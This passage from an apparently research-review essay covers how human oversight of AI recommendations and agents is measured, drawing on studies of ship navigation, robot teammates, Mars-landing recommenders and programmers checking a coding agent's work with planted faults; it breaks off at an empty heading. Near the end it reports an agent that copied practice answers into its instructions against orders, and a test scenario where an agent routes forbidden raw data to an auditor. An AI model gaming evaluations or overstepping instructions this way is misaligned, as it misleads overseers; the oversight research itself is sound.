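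A misunderstanding may explain the shorter search. Müller and colleagues suggest that people checked the box, saw an intact bar and concluded that nothing was wrong. That was a poor inference in this experiment, because each block of 150 trials included 15 in which the AI raised a false alarm and 15 in which the box was misplaced. When the bar in the box was intact, there was a fault elsewhere half the time. Nobody had told the participants this. Explaining that the box is sometimes in the wrong place might have kept them searching, whereas a prompt to look at the box would not have helped.

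Across all trials, the boxes still reduced errors from 24.3 to 12.5 percent, because correct boxes were much more common than misplaced ones. People differed widely in how long they searched, with no clear division between those who relied on the box and those who did not.

### Three steps that tell the failures apart

The pilot study came closest to separating the failures because it combined eye tracking with a knowledge test. For the officer's proposed turn, an experimenter could do it in three steps:

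1. Log whether the officer looked at the line of reasons, and at the radar, before accepting or rejecting the turn.
2. Blank the screens and ask something that only the line could have told him: "Which data did the system use for this proposal?" (AIS only / radar only / both / neither).
3. Ask something that he has to work out. Show a chart of all the vessels, with a mark on those that transmit AIS, and ask which of them the system allowed for.

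The answer in step 2 has to vary between proposals. If the system always used AIS only, an officer could learn this once and never read the line again. The experimenter should also ask the question of some officers who never saw the line. If they do better than chance, officers can get the answer without reading it. In step 3, the chart supplies the facts about the traffic, so an officer who has lost track of the fishing boat can still show that he knows what "AIS only" means.

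| Looked at the line | Step 2 | Step 3 | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Wrong | Wrong | Did not read it | Prompt him to look, or move the line next to the accept button |
| Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Looked without taking it in | Shorten the line or make it plainer |
| Yes | Right | Wrong | Read it but missed what it implies | State the implication: "Boats without AIS are not included" |
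| Yes | Right | Right | None | Nothing |
| No | Right | Right | Already knew, or guessed | Check the question |

A single round can't place an individual officer reliably in this table. Suppose 40 officers skip the line and guess at both questions, which have four options each. About ten will get step 2 right, and two or three will get both right. The experimenter should therefore compare group averages or test each officer on many proposals.

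As with SAGAT, the questions may change how people read later proposals, so the experimenter should ask them only about the last few proposals. An officer may also work out the answer to step 3 only when asked, which Fracker warned could happen with freeze probes, so the experimenter should check whether he had already accepted the turn. If he had, and then correctly says that the system ignored the fishing boat, he probably made the connection too late.

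A question that the line does not answer would be worth adding. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, had 200 people judge two statements about an explanation of a machine-learning model, one about information the explanation gave and one about something it left open. People read too much into the types of explanation they found easiest to understand, and those who did so tended to be overconfident. For the officer, the question could be "How sure was the system that this turn is safe?", with "the line does not say" among the options.

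### Do the remedies work?

Prompts do make people look. In the test-track study by Victor and colleagues, the share of glances away from the road that lasted more than two seconds fell from 11.3 to 7.0 percent when drivers had reminders and fuller instructions, and nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. Some drivers still crashed despite the reminders, and because the study had no group that drove without them in a car that would not brake, it can't show whether they prevented any crashes.

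Teaching people about a system's limits has a mixed record. Of the 60 drivers who had the lesson, 27 percent crashed, compared with 31 percent of the 16 who had read only the manual. That difference could easily be due to chance. Victor and colleagues think that half an hour of faultless driving by the system may outweigh what people learned in a classroom.

Pilots did better with training that was closer to the job. In *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021) gave 19 airline first officers an hour of training on anticipating what the aircraft should do next and checking whether it did. Before and after the training, the pilots monitored simulated flights with planted problems, such as a colleague asking for more flap while the aircraft was flying too fast. Their average score for handling these problems rose from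 2.80 to 3.23 on a four-point scale, and 13 of the 19 improved.

There was no untrained group, so some of this gain may come from practice in the simulator. The pilots who started with the lowest scores improved most, which tends to happen even without training because some low scores are due to bad luck. The scale rated what the pilots did, and a pilot can catch a mistake without being able to explain the automation behind it.

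The evidence for rewriting explanations is less direct. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits explicitly. In the ship experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues, navigators understood complex situations better when the screen showed the system's reasoning, but that screen added information rather than rewording an explanation people had misread. Spillner and colleagues varied the form of explanations while keeping the content the same, and the versions that held people's attention longest mainly made them easier to persuade. The next section covers other designers' approach of making people work with the evidence before they can accept a proposal.

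A simple, direct test of rewriting would be to show one group of officers "Data: AIS only" and another "Data: AIS only. Boats without AIS are not included." If the longer line raises scores in step 3 but not in step 2, the officers had been reading the original without understanding it. If it raises neither, and few of them looked at it according to the log, the wording was not the main problem.

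## Whether better understanding brings better decisions: robot teammates and recommended trajectories

An officer who learns that the system can't detect boats without AIS understands it better, but the ship is safer only if he then rejects the turn. Two groups at the Georgia Institute of Technology have studied how people's knowledge of an AI relates to their performance. One group had people build a house with a robot in a computer game, and the other had them approve or abort simulated landings on Mars. Better information helped some people and slowed others down, and it made the most difference when the AI was wrong.

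### A robot teammate in Minecraft

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) had people build a house of 89 pieces with a simulated robot in the video game Minecraft. The robot gathered wood and stone, crafted simple items and left the surplus in a shared chest, but only the player could build. The player could not send the robot messages.

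Two small decision trees controlled the robot. A decision tree is a series of questions whose answers lead to an action. One tree inferred what the player was doing, such as building or chopping wood. The other, which changed as the house progressed, used that inference and other facts about the game to choose the robot's next job. A player who understood the trees could steer the robot by changing her own work.

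The researchers compared three displays:

- No explanation. The player saw only the game and a view from the robot's position, which the other displays also included.
- A status phrase, such as "Chop Birch Wood" for the robot's job or "Human is Building" for its guess about the player.
- The decision trees themselves, with the branch currently in use highlighted.

### What the explanations did to awareness

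In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Play stopped every two minutes for a SAGAT test, with three multiple-choice questions at each level of awareness. The supplement to *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* lists all the questions. The table paraphrases some of them and gives the results relative to no explanation.

| Level | Typical question | Status phrase | Decision tree |
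|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the robot doing now? How much wood is in the chest? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 2 | True or false: the robot takes the wood in the chest into account. | Better (p < 0.05) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | What will the robot do next if the human repeats the same action? | No significant gain reported | Better (p < 0.05) |

The tree also led to higher level 2 scores than the status phrase (p < 0.05). Unlike in many SAGAT tests, the higher-level questions were mostly about the machine's decisions. One question required people to reason backwards from a job they wanted the robot to do to the conditions that would make the robot do it.

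Part of the gain at level 2 may come from remembering the tree, which displays the facts the robot takes into account. The question about the robot's next action is a better test because viewers have to apply the tree to a new situation. The freezes came at regular intervals, so people could prepare for them, which Endsley's random timing is meant to prevent. The participants were also only watching, so they could study the tree without having to build the house.

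### Faster novices, slower experts

In the second experiment, 30 other people, all with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft, played the game themselves. Each built the house alone and then three times with a robot, once with each display. The researchers told them that the three robots were different, but only the display changed. Half of the participants saw both the robot's choice of job and its guess about what the participant was doing, and the other half saw only its choice of job.

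Paleja and colleagues measured performance by the time taken to finish the house. The solo building times fell into two clusters, so they called the 13 slower players novices and the 17 faster ones experts.

Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with the tree or no explanation, and the tree gave them no benefit. Experts were slower with explanations than without (p < 0.05). They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about them than when it did not.

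The tree had produced the best awareness scores in the first experiment, but it helped neither group build faster. Paleja and colleagues think that reading it took attention away from building. On this account, experts already had a workable idea of what the robot would do, so the tree distracted them and added little. Experts were slower with the fuller display, which fits this explanation. But if the tree was a burden, one might expect workload ratings to differ between the displays, and they did not differ significantly.

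It is also unclear whether the players understood the tree. The researchers tested awareness only on the people who watched, because they did not want freezes to interrupt the players while they built. The novices may have learned how the robot worked but had no time to use the knowledge, or they may have ignored the tree. A few questions at the end of each build would have distinguished these cases.

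Novices and experts had similar opinions, so the researchers pooled them. Participants rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent than the robot without an explanation and felt closer to it. A designer who relied on these ratings would have given the experts a display that slowed them down.

The groups were small, and the researchers divided the participants only after noticing the two clusters. The split is more trustworthy than one based on the final results because the solo build took place before the explanations appeared. Still, the finding is early and needs replication.

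### Later experiments with AI teammates

Two later experiments used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players cook and serve soup within a time limit. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) assigned 50 people to five groups of ten. One group could study the AI's decision tree between rounds, and another played with the same AI without seeing the tree. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

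Players read the tree between rounds, when it could not distract them from cooking, so distraction is not the only reason a tree may fail to help. The trees in this experiment had only two or three possible endings, which left little to learn, and players who only read the tree could not change the AI's behaviour. A third group could edit the tree between rounds. In one of the two kitchens, they scored significantly higher than those who only read it. In the other, where players had to pass each other ingredients, a neural network that nobody could inspect did better than every AI based on a tree. People may benefit from understanding an AI mainly when they can act on what they know, and a more capable AI can outweigh that benefit.

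In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people played a cooking game with an AI that had learned it by trial and error. The AI announced its current step, such as fetching an onion, in text or speech, or gave no explanation. The announcements had no significant effect on performance, though people who received them tended to improve faster. Spoken announcements lowered people's ratings of their bond with the AI. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that speech made people expect a partner, which this AI could not be. It chose a new step at every moment without planning ahead, so players who knew its current step could still be wrong to rely on it to finish that step.

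Most of these participants were experienced gamers, so the result fits the earlier finding that experts gain little from status phrases. The evidence that novices gain from them still comes from 13 people.

Understanding can also change behaviour in a way that lowers scores. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people searched a map for hostile targets with an AI that flew a second aircraft. One group read a six-page description of the AI, another practised with it, and a third did neither. Those who read the description understood the AI's design best and adopted good team strategies soonest, but they played too cautiously to get high scores. Those who practised took more risks, although they reported a weaker understanding of how the AI worked.

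The game gave 10 points for identifying a target and 5 for identifying a weapon, and took away 400 if the player's own aircraft was destroyed. With other point values, the readers' caution might have earned them the better score. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that understanding led to bad decisions.

### Approving a landing on Mars

The Mars experiments are closer to the officer's situation because the person has the final say on a proposal. In Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh's *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), participants commanded a spacecraft that was about to send a probe to the surface. Each landing went as follows:

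1. Some participants saw three screens about the conditions: the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle at which the craft would enter the atmosphere. They judged whether it was safe to attempt a landing, and then saw the AI's answer to the same question.
2. All participants saw a trajectory proposed by the AI, with six charts of matters such as speed, heating and confidence in the landing. Shading marked the dangerous ranges. They decided whether to execute the trajectory or abort.
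3. The AI gave its own verdict.
4. The participants made their final decision.

The researchers varied how much work people had to do before deciding. For the conditions, some people saw nothing, some looked at the screens, and others also answered a question about each screen, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. For the charts, some people only looked, while others graded each chart "good", "bad" or "maybe". Each of six groups did a different combination of these tasks. Ninety people took part in a first phase, in which the AI's verdict was always right, and 90 more in a second, in which it was right 60 percent of the time. Everyone judged ten landings.

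In the first phase, before they knew the AI's verdict, people who had not seen the conditions agreed with it 60 to 85 percent of the time, and those who had seen them agreed 80 to 95 percent of the time. Because the AI was always right, the information improved their own judgement. But after the verdict appeared, agreement rose to about 90 percent in every group, since people could do as well by copying the AI as by understanding the problem.

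Grading the charts did not significantly improve agreement in either phase, and people who graded them reported more mental demand and frustration. Seeing the conditions also took more effort, but people who saw them felt they had performed better.

Srivastava and colleagues treat agreement between the person and the AI as a rough measure of shared situation awareness, meaning that both have the same understanding of what matters for the task. This is reasonable when the AI is always right. In the second phase, the AI was right 60 percent of the time, so they set the ideal agreement at 60 percent. But a person who accepted six verdicts in ten at random would also reach 60 percent agreement, and be right only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

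### Scoring acceptances and rejections separately

A better test mixes right and wrong recommendations and counts how often people accept each kind, as Pharmer and colleagues did with their ship-steering students. Suppose three ship's officers each judge 100 proposed turns, 80 of them right and 20 wrong.

| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
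| Wrong proposals accepted | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 74% | 86% |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Officers A and B have the same overall accuracy, but only B can tell good advice from bad. A accepts nine in ten proposals whether they are right or wrong, and steers into 18 wrong turns. B steers into two wrong turns but refuses 24 proposals that would have been fine.

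The last row comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general willingness to say yes. If R is the proportion of right proposals a person accepts and W the proportion of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(R) − z(W),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For officer B, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.8. Officer C is exactly as good at telling the proposals apart but readier to accept them.

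C's higher accuracy is due to the mix of proposals. If q is the proportion of proposals that are right, then

accuracy = qR + (1 − q)(1 − W).

When 80 percent of the proposals are right, a person who tends to accept them gains more than one who tends to refuse them. If half the proposals were wrong, B and C would both score 80 percent and A would score 50 percent.

Scoring the AI's right and wrong verdicts separately revealed the effect of context in the Mars experiment. People who had seen the conditions accepted more of the AI's right verdicts (close to 100 percent) and fewer of its wrong ones (about 40 percent). These changes partly cancel out when all ten landings are pooled, and the pooled effect on final agreement was not significant (p = 0.08). For the landings where the AI was wrong, context had a significant effect (p = 0.0006), but grading the charts again did not (p = 0.12). The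 analysis compared all three amounts of context at once, so it does not show whether answering questions about the conditions was better than just looking at them.

Ten landings are too few to judge an individual. Each person saw four wrong verdicts, so their acceptance rate for wrong verdicts could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent.

The groups that saw the conditions had two advantages besides a better understanding. First, the AI failed in particular weather, and only these groups saw the screens that showed the weather. Second, the AI always judged the conditions correctly, even when its later verdict on the trajectory was wrong. When it rated the conditions as risky and then recommended landing, participants only had to notice the contradiction.

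The journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, concludes that participants could pinpoint the limits of the AI's capabilities. Their decisions to accept or reject its recommendations are only indirect evidence of this. Someone may reject a landing in a dust storm because storms are dangerous, without knowing that the AI handles storms badly. That person would do worse if the AI failed in weather that looked harmless. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify that the extra information raised awareness, because they had no comparable measure for participants who did not get it. They could have obtained one by asking all participants at the end, "In which of these conditions would you expect the AI to be wrong?"

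### Context or an explanation

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) used the same task to compare information about the conditions with an explanation of the AI's verdict. The analysis covers 180 people, who got neither, one or both. The AI was right 60 percent of the time. Each explanation was one sentence that cited two or three of the charts as the reason for the verdict. When the verdict was wrong, the cited charts were ambiguous or contradicted it, so a careful reader could find the mistake.

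| | Final decisions that were right |
|---|---|
| Neither | About 70% |
| Context, explanation or both | About 80% |

Both kinds of help significantly improved decisions, with no significant difference between them. But people who got only the explanation switched to the AI's answer slightly more often than those who saw the conditions. This tendency is a weakness even though it did not lower the average score, because a person who always copied the AI would have been right only 60 percent of the time. Explanations in real systems may also be less revealing, because a system that has misjudged the weather may well cite charts that support its mistake.

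Two of the four groups came from the earlier experiments, so the researchers did not randomize all participants together. This makes the comparison between old and new groups weaker than one within a single experiment.

The paper also leaves it unclear whether grading the charts helped. The text reports a significant effect on accuracy only for the kind of help, but the accompanying statistics give p = 0.014 for grading as well. Grading may have had an effect that the smaller experiments missed. It was also the main cause of longer decision times. If the published figure is right, people who had neither kind of help and did not have to grade the charts spent roughly three seconds on a landing, hardly enough time to read six charts.

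### How strong the link is

Bakdash and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance. If both follow a bell curve, the operator with the better awareness score in a pair also performs better about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

| Correlation | What it represents | How often the more aware operator does better |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | Bottom of the plausible range for a single result | 45% |
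| 0.26 | Average of 678 results | 58% |
| 0.46 | Average of the significant results that Endsley selected | 65% |
| 0.60 | Top of the plausible range | 70% |

The figure of 0.46 comes from Bakdash and colleagues' 2020 critique of Endsley's synthesis. They went back to 38 of the papers and included the non-significant results, which made up just over half of the 241 results. The average correlation fell to 0.29. The median sample was 24 people, and a study of that size has only a 41 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.29, so a real but modest link would produce many non-significant results.

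*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, the 2026 synthesis that reported a moderate link between awareness and performance, draws on 265 effect sizes. Only some of these measure that link, and the rest measure seven influences on awareness. Task type had the strongest association with awareness, so a single average may not apply to both ships and cockpits.

Measurement error lowers all these correlations. If the awareness test has a reliability of 0.6 and the performance measure 0.8, the observed correlation is about 0.69 times the true one (the square root of 0.6 × 0.8). An observed 0.26 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.38, which still explains only 14 percent of the variation in performance.

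*Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) found a curved relationship between a team's awareness and its performance. A correlation coefficient measures only the linear part of such a relationship.

### Why the link is not stronger

In the Minecraft experiment, how fast people built alone strongly predicted how fast they built with the robot. The published statistics imply that solo speed accounted for about 47 percent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Knowing what the robot will do next does little to help a player who places blocks slowly. Experimenters can reduce the effect of skill differences on their results by measuring solo skill beforehand, as Paleja and colleagues did, or by comparing each person's performance with and without the explanation.

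Workload affects both what people know and whether they can use it. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. An officer may also know that the system has missed the fishing boat but be too busy on the radio to reject the turn in time, so he would score well on the probe but badly on the outcome. The opposite happens when people keep up their performance while losing track of the situation, as the supervisors of drone fleets in *FleetScape* did.

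The value of understanding is hard to measure on easy tasks, where the AI is rarely wrong. When the Mars AI was always right, people made almost the same final decisions whether or not they had seen the conditions. Rejecting more bad advice raises accuracy by the fall in the acceptance rate for bad advice, multiplied by the proportion of advice that is bad. Suppose training on the system's limits cuts acceptance of wrong proposals from 80 to 40 percent and leaves acceptance of right ones unchanged. If 40 percent of proposals are wrong, accuracy rises by 16 percentage points. If 5 percent are wrong, it rises by only 2. A small experiment would miss that gain, even though officers would be making half as many of the mistakes that matter most, which are acceptances of wrong proposals.

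Finally, the probes may cover the wrong facts. In the experiment by Bowers and colleagues, the AI went to the part of the map with the most unidentified targets only if it had at least seven more than any other part. In one of the three quiz questions, participants had to say what the AI would do if the difference was six. A player who had memorised the rule could answer it, but most participants considered such formulas too complex to use during the game. In interviews, 13 people said it helped to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses, especially that its aircraft could cope better with enemy weapons, because they could then give it the dangerous work. Neither the quiz nor the SAGAT questions, which were about the positions and remaining health of the two aircraft, covered this.

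Endsley similarly defends her synthesis by arguing that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is true, but she decided which results were relevant by whether they were significant, which Bakdash and colleagues call circular. Researchers can avoid this by writing down, before the experiment, which question should predict which decision. For the ship's officer, the answer to "Which vessels did the system allow for?" should predict whether he rejects the turn towards the fishing boat, but not how closely he keeps to the planned course. If it doesn't predict rejection even when the study has plenty of officers and gives them enough time to decide, either the question is badly written or officers are not using what they know.

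## All the measures at once: programmers overseeing a coding agent

A programmer using a coding agent describes what she wants in plain language, the agent writes and edits the program files by itself, and she has to judge the finished work. In the Minecraft game, by contrast, people worked beside an AI, and in the Mars landings they approved its proposals one at a time. Like the ship's officer, the programmer is responsible for something a machine worked out, and she may not know what it left out.

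Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 programmers overseeing a coding agent, combining task results, self-ratings, computer logs, eye tracking and heart measurements. They did not ask any scored questions about what the programmers had understood. Other researchers have asked such questions about agents' logs.

### Code with planted faults

Each participant completed six short Python programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each task the agent wrote one function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run automatic checks. They could not see what the checks tested, but the code had to pass them before they could move on. The researchers warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

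Each round contained one task of each kind, in an order that varied between participants:

- The agent's code was correct.
- The code had a silent fault. It passed the checks but broke one of the requirements.
- The code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds. The silent fault was that it ignored refunds. For a member who was charged 50 dollars and refunded 50, the function would return 50 instead of 0. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing with a cancelled charge would reveal this.

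The experimenters planted these faults, called seeded faults, so they knew which test would expose each one and could tell useful checks from useless ones. They divided oversight into three dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived oversight | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Ratings from 1 to 5 of their thoroughness and of their confidence that the code met every requirement |
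| Behavioural oversight | What they visibly did to check | Reading the code, reopening the task description, running their own examples, questioning the agent |
| Effective oversight | Whether the checking worked | Whether they fixed the planted fault |

### Where the checking stopped

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults (39 percent). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower after a miss than after a success.

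By reading participants' messages to the agent and the examples they ran, the researchers worked out how far each person got.

| How far the participant got | Silent faults |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as telling the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Ran a test that exposed the fault, but did not recognise it | 5 |
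| Recognised the fault, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond the compulsory checks, so counting checking activity would have made nearly everyone look careful. Most of the failures were in the second row. The five people who had the wrong output on their screens and did not understand what it meant resemble the pilots who looked at the autopilot's mode and left it unchanged.

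The boundaries between the rows are not exact. Two researchers separately coded a quarter of the material and agreed 75 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. Effective oversight is defined as both noticing a fault and repairing it, so the four people who recognised a fault but failed to fix it count as failures. An officer who only has to refuse a turn mostly needs to notice that something is wrong.

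After participants saw their first-round results, the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28 percent to 51 percent in the second round. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted what the checks showed better. Part of the gain may come from the experiment itself. One participant said failing a task he thought he had done well made him suspect "a trap", a suspicion ordinary work rarely provokes.

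Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Ratings that work only within a person

The thoroughness rating was more useful than the confidence rating, but only for comparing a programmer with himself. When programmers gave their checking a higher thoroughness rating than they usually did, they had generally spent longer and run more examples. But programmers who gave high ratings in general had not checked more than those who gave low ones. One programmer's 3 may mean the same as another's 5, a weakness that SART shares.

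Sixteen participants fixed one silent fault and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But they gave the rating after the task, and finding a hidden fault is a good reason to feel thorough, so the rating may reflect the discovery as much as the checking that led to it.

### Why long times are hard to interpret

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent faults they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. The 10.8 minutes include the repair, so the difference is not evidence that taking more time helps people find faults. A programmer who spotted the refund error in the first minute still had to change the code, or get the agent to change it, and run the checks again.

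Differences between the tasks are also evidence against a simple link. Billing was the quickest task, averaging 6.1 minutes, and had the highest success rate, 75 percent. In a task about overlapping class times, participants took 8.7 minutes and only one of 12 fixed the fault. An experimenter could time detection separately from repair by stopping the clock when participants press a button to report that they suspect something.

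Another solution is to leave out the repair. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied actions proposed by an AI agent. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the contents came from.

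Each person used one of four displays and judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the display showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
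| The same facts, arranged around what the action would result in | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Down the first three rows, people took longer and did better. In the last row, they took less time and did slightly better, but the last display's advantage over the log is uncertain. The adjusted difference in harmful approvals was 8 points in its favor, with a plausible range from 20 points better to 4 points worse.

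People approved fewer harmless requests as the displays showed more information, so part of the improvement could be a general reluctance to approve. But d′, which measures how well people tell good proposals from bad, rises from about 1.3 in the first row to 1.8 in the last. Hossain and colleagues scored comprehension, decisions, time and confidence in the same trials, which the coding study did not do.

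### Pauses, gaze and heartbeat

The programmers were not typing for 62 percent of the time on tasks where they fixed a silent fault, and for 43 percent on tasks where they missed it. The difference (p < 0.001) remains significant after correcting for the 21 keyboard and cursor measures tested. People who pause may be reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. If so, a supervisor who judged attention by activity would rate the more attentive programmers as less attentive.

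The pauses have the same problem as the times, though. A participant who discovers a fault and asks the agent to repair it stops typing while the agent works, which adds to the pauses after the discovery. Comparing only the pauses before the first sign of suspicion would be a better test.

Gaze did not reliably indicate whether people fixed the fault. Across all participants, people made fewer fixations per minute on tasks where they fixed the fault (147) than on tasks where they missed it (167). But the 16 people who fixed one fault and missed the other made more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. The first difference probably reflects who the successful people were rather than how they behaved when they succeeded. The fixation rates were averages over whole tasks, so they don't show whether anyone looked at the faulty line.

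Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not differ between fixed and missed faults either. They mostly showed people calming down as the session went on.

### After a visible failure

Overall, a visible failure did not put participants on their guard, contrary to what Dissanayake and colleagues expected. Participants fixed 39 percent of the silent faults that came before the visible failure in a round and 40 percent of those that came after it. Timing seemed to matter, however. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults (50 percent) that came immediately after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9 percent) when a task with correct code came in between, perhaps because one success was enough to make them relax.

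That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The 11 tasks came from six people, and a test that treats each person as one case gives p = 0.046. The tasks differed greatly in difficulty, and the researchers name only two that appeared in both groups, so their correction for difficulty relies on little data.

The reported counts are also slightly inconsistent. Twelve successes and one success make 13 of 35, or 37 percent, but the reported 40 percent requires 14. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18 percent, and Fisher's exact test on the tasks gives p of about 0.14. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. A stronger test would include many more people and vary the number of correct tasks between the failure and the next fault.

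### How many faults to plant, and how often

Each programmer met only two silent faults, far too few to judge an individual. Airport security gives a rough idea of how many are needed. Many airports project stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real bags and record whether the screener reacts. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

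They found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. Screeners' scores also predicted whether they caught people the airport had instructed to try to smuggle real prohibited items through. This is unusually good evidence that finding planted faults reflects the ability to find real ones.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

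kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

With two planted faults instead of 100, k is 0.02, and a reliability of 0.7 falls to about 0.04. This estimate comes from luggage screening, so it is only an indication for code, but it suggests that results on the two silent faults are almost no help in telling which programmer is the better overseer. A reliability of 0.9, which is advisable if someone could lose their job over the score, would take nearly 400 planted images.

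People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that miss rates fell and false alarms rose as targets became more common. In one condition, where 10 percent of cases were targets, people missed more than half of them. The airport planted threats in 2.9 percent of bags, while the coding agent's first attempt was wrong in two tasks out of three. Programmers whose agent is nearly always right may therefore catch fewer than 39 percent of its silent faults.

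The coding study also had 72 tasks with correct code, but the paper does not report how often people changed that code needlessly. We therefore cannot tell from its success rates whether people succeeded through skill or because they distrusted the code in general.

A similar problem affects *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which planted wrong suggestions in a tool that completes lines of code as students type. For example, a student who needed to count up might see a line that counted down. Among 55 students, those who accepted more suggestions with a single keystroke also accepted more of the planted ones (a correlation of 0.73). Some of this correlation is automatic, because a student who accepts everything also accepts the planted lines. The average time students looked at a suggestion before acting was only weakly related to catching the planted ones (0.26).

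### Questions about what the agent did

A coding agent that runs for an hour leaves a long log of its reasoning, commands and file changes. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a clearer display helps people understand such logs. Eight people each read two logs, one in the new display and one in an older display, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each. The questions covered the agent's overall activity, how long it spent on each part, which files it produced, which commands it ran and what went wrong.

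People answered 93 percent of questions correctly with the new display and 80 percent with the older one, and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. The gain in accuracy is partly due to one person who scored 50 percent with the older display, while the other seven averaged about 84 percent with it. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports bigger gains from a larger test, in which 20 people answered one question about each of ten log excerpts.

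These tests are close to SPAM, since people could look at the log while they answered, and an experimenter can check the answers. But people can answer most of the AgentGUI test's questions by finding the right place on the screen. In one of its logs, the agent had to improve the instructions given to a model that answers medical questions. It copied the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, which it had been told not to do, and scored 100 percent on those questions but 42 percent on the real test. A reader could list every file the agent wrote and still think it had done well.

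In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company reviewed a web-search agent's work and decided whether its answer was right. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Study | What people had to do | Correct, older display | Correct, new display | Time, older and new |
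|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 8 people | Answer questions about the log | 80% | 93% | 145 s, 90 s |
| Yan and colleagues, 20 people | Answer questions about the log | 76% | 95% | 100 s, 44 s |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people | Judge whether the agent's answer was right | 73% | 77% | 233 s, 221 s |

The new display hardly improved people's judgement. When they wrongly accepted a bad answer, they were also more confident using the display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 without it. In the group's earlier tests, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. All three studies are small and used different logs, so the contrast may be partly due to chance. Still, an experimenter testing whether a display improves oversight should ask both kinds of question about the same log.

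The experimenter could likewise ask programmers, just after they accept the billing code, what it will return for a charge of 50 dollars and a refund of 50. Someone who answers "zero" wrongly thinks the code subtracts the refund. The correct answer is "50", and a programmer who gives it understands the code but must have misread or forgotten the requirement.

### When there is no second try

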